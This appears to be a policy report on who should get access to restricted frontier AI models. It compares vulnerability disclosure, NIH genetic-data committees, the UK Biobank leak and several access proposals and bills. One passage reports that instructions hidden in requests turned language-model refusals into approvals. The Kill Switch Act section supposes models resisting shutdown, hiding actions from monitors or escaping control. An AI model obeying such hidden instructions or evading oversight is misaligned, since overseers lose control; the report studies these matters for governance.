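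Today a researcher normally writes to the maker first. If the maker doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several companies, a centre such as CERT/CC can pass on the report and keep everyone to one timetable. The maker reproduces the flaw, identifies the affected versions and prepares a fix. The two sides then publish on an agreed day, so that users can install the update as soon as attackers can read about the flaw. If the maker takes too long, the researcher may publish anyway. CERT/CC normally waits 45 days after the first report, while Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. Both groups set their own deadlines, which have no legal force.

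Legal protection for researchers came late. Aspen Digital credits the shared norms with making it possible, and with creating a market in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports. Once companies had a common description of responsible behaviour, they could promise not to sue researchers who followed it. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for testing security in good faith. That policy does not stop private lawsuits, and a later administration could withdraw it.

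Aspen Digital's paper claims that the norms sped up security work but gives no measurements. A 2010 study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang provides better evidence. It used records from CERT/CC and a commercial database to examine how quickly makers repaired flaws. At any given moment, a maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair if the flaw was already public. This supports deadlines, since a maker that expects publication has a reason to hurry. But the study does not show how much the private warning period or the coordination centres contribute, and a repair protects only the people who install it.

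Deadlines also do little to get flaws fixed in software that nobody has time to maintain, as the backlog of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects showed in 2026. Governments also complicate disclosure, because an intelligence agency may want to keep a flaw secret and use it. The United States and other countries have created review procedures to weigh that use against the public's safety.

### Applying to dbGaP

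The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, runs dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their health and other traits. Scientists remove names and other identifiers before they submit data, but a genome can sometimes still identify someone. Volunteers may also have agreed to only certain kinds of research. For these reasons, 21 of the 28 human genetic repositories that NIH runs or supports restrict access, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

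The applicant must be a senior researcher who supervises others, as NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* explains. Students and laboratory staff can't apply, though they may work on an approved project. NIH (2026) set out the rest of the procedure in a filing to the White House budget office:

1. The researcher fills in an online form, choosing the datasets, describing the planned study, and naming any collaborators and the institution's head of information technology.
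2. A signing official, who has the legal power to bind the university, reviews the form. Both people sign an agreement not to sell the data, share it with anyone outside the application or try to identify the volunteers. They also confirm that they will meet NIH's security rules.
3. A data access committee of federal employees decides whether the study fits the limits on the data. If volunteers agreed only to research on diabetes, for example, the committee should refuse a study of schizophrenia.
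4. Access lasts one year. The researcher then reports on progress and asks for another year, or closes the project and certifies that the data is gone.

NIH estimates that the first application takes the researcher 45 minutes and the signing official 30. It also publishes the names and institutions of the people who request data, so that volunteers can find out who is using the data and why.

Researchers must report any breach of the agreement within 24 hours of discovering it. The committee's chair then finds out what happened and takes steps to protect the data. NIH can suspend access or demand a plan to correct the problem.

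NIH's system provides a governed route to genetic data, but it has an important gap in how it handles appeals. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls on virus data that could help train dangerous AI models, and uses NIH's system as an example of what to avoid. It says that NIH's decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal and that scientists have found some of them arbitrary. It recommends that any new system guarantee a decision within a set time and an appeal to someone neutral.

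### Waiting times and uneven committees

*Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) describes how long a childhood cancer project at the University of California, Santa Cruz, waited for data. A straightforward application to a data repository took two to three months on average, and complicated ones took up to six. After identifying a useful dataset, the team needed five to six months on average to get access and prepare the data.

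Committees caused only part of this delay, since the university's own lawyers also had to review each agreement. One request to a Canadian partner needed approval from Canada's finance ministry. Even after approval, the team sometimes found that a repository had mislabelled the data and that the project couldn't use the data.

A committee's own review can be much shorter. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh et al., 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 35 committee members around the world. About 42% said their committee usually took a week or less, while 27% said it took at least four weeks. NIH's committees also vary. The National Cancer Institute's committee takes less than two days to approve requests for the data behind *Feasibility of whole genome and transcriptome profiling*, while the committee responsible for the data behind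 *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* typically takes several weeks.

Incomplete forms were the most common cause of delay in the survey, mentioned by 71% of committee members. About a third mentioned checking the researcher's identity, and 29% said that members disagreed over what the rules on a dataset allowed. Better forms could solve the first problem with little effort. The other two are harder to solve, partly because 71% of members did not have committee work in their job description. Six members said their committee received more than 100 requests a month, but only two said theirs reviewed that many.

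Committees also decide in different ways. In the survey, 41% of members said their committee needed unanimity, 41% said a majority was enough, and 15% said the chair made the final decision. The same application could therefore succeed before one committee and fail before another. The sample is small and includes volunteers from a group that was already working on common standards, so its percentages are only a rough guide to committees in general.

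### Approvals and violations

NIH's committees received about 47,200 requests in the 2023 financial year and approved about 78% of them, according to GAO. NIH's 2026 filing gives an average of 4,430 requests a year for dbGaP, so the two figures probably count different things. An earlier NIH tally counted 30,374 requests since 2007, of which about two-thirds (20,272) were approved. Most requests are approved, but the totals leave out researchers who gave up before applying.

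Recorded violations are rare. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* lists 38 among 42,292 approved requests up to July 2018, or about one in 1,100. Some of these happened because an error in dbGaP's own settings sent scientists the wrong data.

GAO counted another 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were only failures to credit an NIH database in a publication, which GAO did not consider a security problem. The rest included seven studies that went beyond what the committee had approved, seven security breaches and three cases of unapproved people using the data. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases and was still investigating nine in September 2024. It often did not punish researchers who reported a mistake themselves and corrected it quickly, which gives others a reason to report their own mistakes.

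These low numbers include only the violations NIH learned of from annual reports, from researchers who admitted them and from whistleblowers. NIH did not routinely check whether researchers had encrypted the data or locked up their servers, and GAO warned that it might therefore be missing violations. By GAO's figures, the committees approved roughly 37,000 requests in 2023 alone, so the 40 known cases are a tiny fraction of six years' approvals. Either genetic researchers break the rules unusually rarely or NIH finds few of the violations.

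Weak checks can also lead to blanket bans. HHS OIG's *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health To Strengthen Controls*, an audit by the US health department's inspector general, criticised NIH for not considering the risks posed by foreign researchers. In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject every new request from "countries of concern" such as China, though they had previously approved such requests at about the same rate as others. NIH told GAO that a few requests had raised doubts about who was really making them, and that it could not properly examine the more than 2,500 requests a year from these countries.

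### Secure research environments and the Five Safes

For most of the history of controlled access, researchers downloaded a copy of the data. NIH can suspend a researcher's account, but it can't take back the downloaded file, just as a developer can't take back model weights it has given out.

A *secure research environment*, also called a trusted research environment, keeps the data on the provider's computers. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that scientists bring their analysis programs to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. A researcher might leave with a table of average blood pressure by age, for instance, but not with each patient's measurements. These environments already operate in England, Wales and the United States.

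Providers often group these protections under five headings, the *Five Safes*. Each covers a different way access can go wrong, and weakness in one can undo the others. This happened at UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. In April 2026, sellers offered some of its data on a Chinese shopping site.

| | What the provider asks | What happened at UK Biobank |
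|---|---|---|
| **Safe people** | Who will use the data? | In two of three cases, someone outside the approved team used a member's account |
| **Safe projects** | Is the research an acceptable use? | The charity had approved the health projects involved |
| **Safe data** | Could the data identify someone? | It contained no names or addresses, but one seller offered records on all 500,000 volunteers |
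| **Safe settings** | Can users work only in a controlled system? | Most new projects had to use the charity's platform from 2024 |
| **Safe outputs** | Does anyone check what leaves? | No |

An inquiry by UK Biobank (2026) found that users could download their results without anyone checking whether the files also contained volunteers' records. The charity's rules forbade taking such records, but neither the rules nor its technical controls stopped people from offering the data for sale. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, though it relied heavily on the Chinese institutions' accounts and could not verify them independently.

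UK Biobank learned of the sale from an anonymous email. None of its own searches had detected the listings, so the independent risk expert who assisted the inquiry thought UK Biobank might otherwise never have found out. Older copies were also still outside the platform, and about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted data they no longer had a right to keep. *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, by the British privacy campaign group medConfidential, criticised the inquiry for leaving out more than 500 other occasions when volunteers' data had appeared online. UK Biobank has said of such cases that a small proportion of its more than 20,000 approved scientists posted data unintentionally.

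Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimated that checking their outputs by hand would occupy about 80 full-time staff. It had begun work on an automatic system before the leak but did not expect to have one until early 2027. After the leak, it closed the platform to everyone at the British government's request. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*, a notice to researchers, announced a gradual reopening from September, without downloads at first. Only researchers who were up to date with their training, reports and deletions could return. UK Biobank also extended every project by six months to make up for the interruption.

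NIH's All of Us programme, which is collecting data from more than a million Americans, has more safeguards. GAO describes random audits and automatic alerts when someone moves a large amount of data. Yet HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* found that NIH had not made sure the programme limited approved users as its own policies required. ExecutiveGov reported that one recommendation was to prevent downloads of detailed participant records. NIH accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations.

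### What carries over to AI models

A software flaw stops mattering once the maker has repaired it and users have installed the update. A restricted model has no equivalent end point, because it can look for flaws in any program, and repairing one flaw does not make the model safer to release. Its special status ends when competitors catch up or the developer trusts its safeguards, and neither has a set date.

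Disclosure deadlines also rely on a threat that applicants for AI access can't make. A researcher who reports a flaw can publish it, so the maker gains nothing by ignoring the report. A hospital that asks for a restricted model has nothing to publish if the developer never replies. A deadline for access decisions would therefore need either someone with power over the developer to enforce it or a developer that cared about its reputation.

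Other parts of vulnerability disclosure transfer more easily to AI access. Companies publish how they handle reports while keeping the flaws secret, and AI developers can likewise publish their access rules without revealing their security checks. The two systems also overlap, because the flaws that approved partners find in open-source code go to the same overstretched maintainers who handle other vulnerability reports.

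Genetic data differs from a model mainly in how long it stays useful and how narrowly a committee can define its use. A tumour dataset will contain the same tumours next year, so a three-month wait is irritating but rarely ends a project. But Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 after nine weeks, so an applicant who waited as long as the Santa Cruz team often did could have been approved for a model that was already out of date.

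This is a good reason to approve organisations instead of starting again with each model. Lawson and colleagues point to a similar idea in genetics, a digital "passport" that would let a researcher prove their identity and permissions to several repositories. But a new model may be much more dangerous than the last, so an earlier approval may no longer be reasonable. Basic checks on identity and security can carry over, but a large increase in ability should prompt a review of what the organisation is allowed to do.

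Judging an applicant's purpose is harder when the request is for a general-purpose AI model than when it is for genetic data. An NIH committee can compare a proposed study with what the volunteers agreed to, while a security firm's plan to "test client systems" covers thousands of possible requests to the model. An AI developer can still approve a type of work, but it has to learn more from what the user does afterwards.

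Checking outputs has the same problem. UK Biobank needs to know whether a file contains individual records, which software can often detect. A similar check cannot settle whether to release a working exploit, because an approved tester may need it. Anthropic's scanning product avoids some of this difficulty by reporting flaws without providing exploits. This controls what leaves the system, much as a secure research environment does.

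Developers can monitor a hosted model more closely than NIH can monitor a downloaded file, but only if someone reads the records. UK Biobank obtained its platform's archived logs, going back to mid-2024, and began reviewing them only after the leak. A developer that reports few violations should therefore also publish how many users it audited.

The signing official is probably the easiest feature to copy. Signing takes an administrator half an hour, and because the agreement also binds the institution, it gives the institution a reason to supervise its staff. Account sharing still happened at the Chinese hospitals, where institutions had also signed agreements, so technical checks are needed as well. Requiring a signing official also excludes people without an institution. At dbGaP these are mostly students and independent scholars, but in computer security they would include many freelance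 researchers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

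## Proposals for standing rules on access

Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed several ways to decide in advance who may use a restricted AI model. Most of the proposals cover who should get access, while two bills in the US Congress mainly cover when the government may take it away.

### Access policies written by developers

Kembery and Reed would let developers decide who gets access but require them to explain beforehand how they will decide. The leading developers already publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take in response. Kembery and Reed want each developer to add a *Responsible Access Policy*. It would contain tests of what a model can do under each kind of access, an assessment of the risks from each group of users, and commitments about when the developer will grant or revoke access.

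Before widening access, for instance by letting the public fine-tune a model, a company would run tests with a pass mark set in advance and name who was accountable for the decision. It would also report what would lead it to change the decision. If the evidence was unclear, it could first let a group use the model through a closely monitored connection and study how they used it.

Such a commitment would have been useful to Glasswing's partners in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after saying that no developer it knew of had good enough safeguards. If the company had published its test for a release, such as outside attackers failing to find a universal jailbreak within a set number of hours, partners could have anticipated the change.

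Companies have since adopted part of the idea, mostly outside their safety frameworks. Toh and Jain reviewed versions of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks up to April 2025 and found little about who may get access to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish rules for applicants in the terms of their cyber security programmes. OpenAI has also measured how many advanced requests its models complete in each tier, which is close to the testing Kembery and Reed asked for. But neither company's terms include criteria for when a restricted model will open to more people.

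The proposal is weakest on enforcement, because a company that writes its own policy can rewrite it. Kembery and Reed concede that a developer may favour whichever arrangement attracts the most paying customers. They also worry that a policy that works badly could still reduce the demand for legislation. They would address these problems by defining terms such as "trusted third party" precisely enough for outsiders to notice when a company breaks its own rules. Outsiders could then complain but could not make the company comply.

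### Matching the restriction to the model and the defender

*Differential access* is a strategy in which a developer helps defenders as deliberately as it obstructs attackers. The developer first estimates how well a model can hack, allowing for what others could build on top of it. It then picks a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source code, and ranks possible users by their *maturity* (whether they can use and protect the model properly) and *criticality* (how much other people depend on them).

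The developer then chooses how tightly to restrict the model. If the model's abilities are modest, the developer *promotes access* by opening it widely, and may offer money or early use to defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it. If the model is more capable, the developer *manages access* by checking users' identities and limiting what each can do. If the model would give almost anyone the hacking power of a hostile state, the developer *denies by default* and admits very few users. It still gives some defenders access, because attackers may obtain similar abilities through theft, by using open models or by building their own.

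The strategy includes sample schemes from 2025. One gives access to a small group of trusted defenders who work quickly to find and repair software flaws, much like Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in 2026. Another is for a model so capable that hardly anyone should use it directly. Its operator, perhaps a government, keeps the model to itself and uses it to stage attacks on organisations that want to test their defences.

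Suppose a rural hospital with two technical staff wants such a test. Many patients depend on the hospital, but it could not protect a login to the model, so ordinary vetting would probably deny it access. Under this scheme, the hospital proves that it owns its network and agrees which machines the operator may attack, and when. The operator runs the model against them and gives the hospital a list of the ways in, most urgent first, without working attack code. The hospital or a contractor makes the repairs, and the operator repeats the attack to check them. Checking that the hospital owns the network is much easier for the operator than deciding whether to trust the hospital with the model.

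The operator would need enough staff to test every hospital that asked, and its records would show how to break into all of them. A government might also be tempted to keep some of the flaws secret for its own spies to use. The strategy as a whole is meant as flexible guidance that developers can adapt and combine, which makes it practical for them but gives a rejected applicant no rule to cite.

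### Five questions for a public framework

In a paper published by Aspen Digital, Comcast employees propose a public standard, *Responsible Advanced Access*, to replace each developer's private choices about access. They leave the detailed rules to a public debate, but list five questions that any framework should answer and sketch possible answers.

| Question | Their answer | What it leaves open |
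|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations whose disruption would harm security, the economy or public safety, or whose technology would yield useful findings | How serious the disruption must be |
| What must participants do? | Protect the model, test in a structured way and share lessons promptly | How promptly |
| How does access grow? | In phases, so that repairs can begin before more organisations join | What ends a phase |
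| Who coordinates? | Existing American bodies, such as industry councils and a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications | Whether developers must follow them |
| Who defines the rules? | Clear terms of use, thresholds for misuse and penalties set in advance | Who writes and enforces them |

Their best point is that coverage can have gaps, because power stations, telephone networks and banks run on different software and equipment, and no AI company knows all of it well enough to choose the right defenders in every industry. They also raise cost, which most proposals neglect. An operator that finds flaws faster has to pay for repairs sooner, so they suggest governments may need to help, as governments sometimes have with ordinary software flaws.

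Comcast has a good chance of qualifying for access, and it also has an interest in who coordinates it. Two of the paper's four authors co-chair committees of the communications industry's council, and one of those two has led a working group for the presidential advisory committee. Both bodies are among those the paper suggests could coordinate access. The two authors' experience is relevant, but small companies without a seat on such councils would have reason to worry about how these bodies would handle access.

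The authors say that the necessary authority already exists and that their plan needs no heavy regulation or licensing. But the bodies they name mostly bring people together and give advice. If Anthropic refused to admit a telephone company that met every published criterion, an industry council could only object.

### Sorting models into tiers

Toh and Jain propose that a regulator or standards body sort AI systems into three tiers. *AI for Learning* covers deliberately limited systems that anyone may download and use anonymously. *AI for Exploration* covers systems for research and development, with identity checks that become stricter as the systems become more capable. *Full-Scale Frontier AI* is available only to vetted organisations, on terms that let the provider record their use and withdraw their access.

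The regulator scores each system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combined measure of its stated purpose and demonstrated safety. Each score points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>field</sub>, *T*<sub>use and safety</sub>)

For example, a school tutoring program with modest knowledge would probably be placed in Tier 3 if it could also act alone for long periods and had authority to spend the school's money. The rule stops a developer from getting a lower tier just by calling a powerful system educational.

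Toh and Jain also put a ceiling on how widely a system may be available, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download it anonymously). The ceiling must never rise as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous or more dangerous in its field, and must never fall as it is shown to be safer. They define the ceiling as the widest access that keeps the expected risk within the regulator's tolerance. But they don't specify how to calculate the risk or how much to tolerate, so two regulators could follow these rules and set very different ceilings.

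The tiers are also too coarse for current products. On a strict reading, Claude Fable 5 belongs in Tier 3 with Mythos 5, even though Fable 5 has stricter safeguards, because good safeguards can widen access within a tier but cannot move a model below the tier its capabilities require. Anthropic would have had to stop selling Fable 5 to the general public. A workable version would need to classify the model together with its safeguards.

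Toh and Jain acknowledge that their plan would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands, and that some developers would publish their models' weights anyway. They want an international standards body to set the criteria, as one already does for internet protocols, and national institutes to apply them. Most of those institutes lack the legal powers they would need. The American and British ones, for example, currently test models by agreement.

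### Managed access to biological tools

Few safeguards exist inside AI tools that design proteins or plan changes to a genome. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) explain in *BioFirewall* that most protection comes from chatbots that refuse dangerous requests and from companies that check DNA orders before filling them. At the design stage in between, there have been recommendations but no working system.

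In a 2026 framework, Carter and Butchello recommend basing permission on both the risk of the tool and the verified legitimacy of the user. A student might use a low-risk tool without any check, while an established laboratory would need approval for a dangerous one. This improves on classifying only the tools, because the same tool can be open to one person and closed to another. Ali and colleagues knew of no published system that had implemented the framework's controls before their own.

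*BioFirewall* is software that examines a plan for editing the human genome before anyone carries it out, and allows it, refuses it or flags it for review. It uses fixed rules because language models proved unreliable at this task. Among the open models tested, instructions hidden in a request could turn a refusal into an approval, but they did not change the result from the fixed rules.

The software refused none of the 288 legitimate plans in its test. If those plans count as independent, the true rate of wrongful refusals is probably below about 1%. But the researchers produced them from only three templates, and if only the templates count as independent, the rate could be as high as 63%. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the software would treat an unusual but legitimate project.

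BioFirewall also leaves the harder half of the design unfinished, because it can connect to an authority that verifies users but doesn't provide one. Universities could vouch for their scientists, as they do for access to genetic data, but someone would still have to decide which universities qualify and how to handle researchers who don't belong to one.

A regulator would also have to define what verified users may do. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, offer a way to do this for chatbots, where they found little guidance on access for verified researchers. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 test questions in three groups:

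- 249 on a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. A model should refuse these even to most scientists, and biosecurity specialists who wanted to test it would need further vetting.
- 149 on legitimate research with notable potential for misuse, which a model could answer for verified scientists.
- 144 on ordinary biology, including some harmless questions that sound alarming, which a model should answer for everyone.

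With the third group, a tester can measure wrongful refusals as well as dangerous answers. A developer that reported only how often its model refused dangerous questions could get a perfect score with a model that refused every biology question.

### Two American bills on taking access away

On 23 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills that would give the government a legal procedure for restricting AI models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Both procedures are more detailed than the one the Commerce Department used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

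| | The June order | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| **Grounds** | Export-control rules | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already happened |
| **Time limit** | None stated | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None |
| **What ends it** | Unclear | Conditions that the order must state | Not specified |
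| **Disclosure** | No duty to publish | Congress sees every order, the public only final ones | A report to Congress |
| **Courts** | One lawsuit, no ruling | Review of final orders | Review if the company asks within 60 days |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could restrict the whole model, or only its use by particular people, for particular purposes or through particular channels. The Secretary could therefore block one suspicious group of customers without shutting the model down for everyone.

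The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide and would have to show that the evidence supports the order. A final order would need written findings, and each renewal would need new findings. The Secretary would have to lift an order once its stated conditions were met.

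These limits would help in a long dispute but much less in a short one. The June order lasted 18 days, so a similar order could begin and end while still provisional. Commerce would not have to publish it, and courts could review it before a final order only on a constitutional claim. The hearing is for developers, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech could not take part. Still, Congress would receive a copy within three days, and Anthropic would know what it had to do to get its models back. Requiring the Secretary to publish a short notice of each provisional order would remove much of the remaining secrecy with little downside.

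One clause of the bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But officials might avoid the clause by giving a different reason. In June, the Commerce Department relied on rules about foreign military intelligence. In a suit under the clause, a court would have had to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

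The bill also leaves a gap by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The responsible official could raise that threshold but not lower it. Toh and Jain note that developers are learning to get more ability from the same computing power. A dangerous model could therefore fall below the threshold, and neither the emergency procedure nor the protection against improvised orders would apply to it.

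The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a governed access route for outside evaluators. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation that could see their unredacted records at any time. The organisation would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The licensing rules would cover conflicts of interest and the grounds for losing a licence. But each developer would choose its own verifier, so verifiers might compete to be lenient.

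The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to give outside assessors access to a model to check for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists laws in California, New York and Illinois among the bill's targets. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticises it for allowing employees to report incidents but not protecting them from dismissal.

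The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Large developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so after a model had resisted a shutdown, hidden its actions from monitors, escaped control, or unintentionally caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The developer would have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affected them, which no one was required to do in June. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would be considered denied if the Secretary did not reply within five days.

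The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill partly as a response to the June order, for which it says Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly". But on a natural reading, the bill would not have allowed that order, because Commerce feared that people would misuse Fable 5, whereas the bill requires an incident in which the model itself misbehaved. The bill also would not stop Commerce from using export law again.

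Neither bill had passed the House by mid-September. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

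### Company, independent body or statute

The proposals disagree most about who should make the final decision. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, how to make developers protect their models from theft. They examined seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and interviewed experts. They rated government-enforced standards highest for security and compliance but worst for the burden on companies, and self-regulation the reverse. Their ratings apply only partly to access, because a slow access procedure also burdens the defenders waiting for the model, which makes everyone less secure.

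The main reasons to let the companies decide who gets access are their speed and knowledge. A developer knows its model best, can see how customers use it, and can close an account the same day. It can also revise its rules as quickly as its models change. A legislature could hardly have kept up with Anthropic, which went from inviting partners to publishing an application procedure in six months and replaced its restricted model several times in 2026.

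Advocates of an independent body reply that choosing defenders involves political judgements that no company has a mandate to make. Even a simple rule such as "responsible defenders first" doesn't settle whether an American cloud company should come before another country's cyber security agency. Some critics of Glasswing therefore want a democratically accountable body to set the criteria. Such a body could also hear rejected applicants' complaints in confidence, with no commercial interest in the outcome. But its fairness would depend on who appointed it. The organisations that the US government approved for Mythos 5 in June, for example, were all American.

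The case for a statute is that it can bind the government as well as the developer. Anthropic's own access rules could not protect its customers from the June order, and an independent body's rules would not have either. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whichever law the president uses, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule the decision. The FRONTIER Act would provide some of this, but not a congressional override.

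Congress could let developers, rather than officials, choose partners but require them to publish their criteria, answer applications by a deadline and give reasons for refusals. Mitch and colleagues' work suggests a milder version, in which the government sets such conditions only for companies that want to sell to it. Neither bill includes such requirements, so a hospital that applied for access to a restricted model would have no more right to an answer than it has now.

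## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the table below, "none" means the published terms lack the feature, and "unknown" means the public record does not settle the matter.

| Case | Published criteria | Decision-maker | Time limit | Reasons for refusal | Appeal | Conditions and monitoring | Revocation | Independent oversight | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
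| **GPT-2 partners** (2019) | None | OpenAI | None | Unknown | None | Non-commercial agreement; no monitoring of copies | Not of copies | None | Contract |
| **LLaMA** (2023) | Eligible groups only | Meta | None | Unknown | None | Research licence; no monitoring of copies | Licence, not the file | None | Contract |
| **Glasswing** (April to October 2026) | Partial, after selection | Anthropic | None | None | None | Defensive use; unpublished security rules | Possible; grounds unknown | None | Contract |
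| **Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program** (from October 2026) | Detailed for two tiers | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Targets for two tiers | Unknown | Identity checks only; otherwise reapply | Records of use; list of banned activities | At Anthropic's discretion, for breaches | None | Contract |
| **OpenAI's Daybreak** (2026) | Partial | OpenAI | None | Few details | None | Internal use; monitoring | Exact grounds for account security only | None | Contract |
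| **June export order** (2026) | None | Commerce Secretary | None | Legal provisions only | None, short of a lawsuit | A ban, then an approved list | At any time | Courts, but no ruling | Export law, disputed |
| **White House trusted partners** (2026) | None | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | No enforceable right | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Executive order |
| **Safety testers, by agreement** | Unknown | Developer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Confidentiality; sometimes redaction | Possible | Unknown | Mostly voluntary agreements |
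| **Safety testers, EU code** | "Appropriate" access for qualified evaluators | Developer first | None to decide; 20 working days for most tests | Unknown | Unknown | Set by the developer | Unknown | EU officials | AI Act and a voluntary code |
| **Vulnerability disclosure** | Makers' reporting rules | Software maker | Often 45 or 90 days | Not applicable | The researcher can publish | Silence until an agreed day | Not applicable | Coordination centres | Mainly custom |
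| **NIH genetic data** | Limits for each dataset | Federal committee | Unknown | Unknown | Difficult or impossible | Yearly renewal; few checks | Account, not downloaded files | Public auditors | Federal policy and contract |

The companies' schemes all rest on contracts, which protect only the parties that a company admits, so a rejected applicant has no contract to enforce. People usually have more protection against a government's decisions than against a company's, yet the US government published no criteria in either of its two AI cases. As far as is publicly known, no AI scheme in the table lets a rejected applicant appeal to an outside reviewer, short of going to court.

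### A water utility's four routes

Suppose a regional water utility supplies 400,000 people and has six technical staff. Its pumps and valves run on control software bought from a supplier years ago, and the staff want to use a restricted model to find flaws before an attacker does. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a notice from WaterISAC, which sends security warnings to American water utilities, relays reporting that old control technology puts the sector at notable risk. WaterISAC's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) told utilities to expect the first attacks using a flaw to come sooner after its disclosure.

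Under Glasswing, the utility could have read the names of eleven partners in April and a general description of the others. It could write to Anthropic, but there was no application form, and if nobody replied it had no refusal to contest. In June Anthropic added water companies, and estimated that an attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The utility serves 0.4% of that number. Its supplier had a better chance, because Anthropic was also admitting companies whose code many other organisations rely on. The utility could not easily plan around a proper application route, because Anthropic had given no timeline for one, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

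Since October the utility has been able to apply for Defense Access, the lowest tier of Anthropic's replacement programme. An administrator gives the utility's legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. The utility also has to confirm that staff sign in with two-factor authentication and that it replaces its API keys every seven days. Anthropic recommends this tier for most operators of critical infrastructure and aims to decide on applications within two days.

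Even an approved utility might be unable to get its control software checked. Anthropic's scanning product examines source code that the customer owns, and a utility that bought its software may have only the finished program. A full mock attack requires Red Team Access. To get it, an in-house team needs a named leader, proof of an established security programme and evidence of its testing skills. A utility with six technical staff would probably hire outside testers, in which case Anthropic asks the testing firm to apply. The firm then needs a second approval before it can work for clients.

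The utility also has to consider its own data, because Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep records of their use. EPA, the US environmental regulator, has warned water utilities about an AI company that asked for a year of operating logs, since data from several utilities could together reveal weaknesses. If staff at many utilities pasted such logs into the same model, the developer's records could become a similar collection. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep these records in cloud storage they control, but has not yet made this generally available.

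The utility can learn more about what Daybreak offers than about its chances of being accepted. OpenAI publishes which models each tier covers and says the utility may test systems it owns, operates or has explicit permission to analyse. It recommends that most security teams start with the Blue tier. The utility's administrator would describe its security skills and planned work, then wait for a decision, for which no date is set. To get a subsidy, the utility would fill in another OpenAI form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, which warns that applying does not guarantee funding, access to a model or any particular timeline. If OpenAI refused, the utility could keep using the ordinary models, but the terms don't provide a reviewer it could write to.

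On the White House route, the utility could ask CISA, the civilian cyber security agency, for help getting security tools, because the executive order includes local utilities among the organisations CISA should help. To become a trusted partner, it would do better to approach a developer. The government approved the initial GPT-5.6 customers, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that in practice it shared names and the government gave feedback. Officials would probably never have considered a utility that OpenAI didn't know. The utility could not have used the order to contest its exclusion, because the Federal Register text rules out any enforceable right under it.

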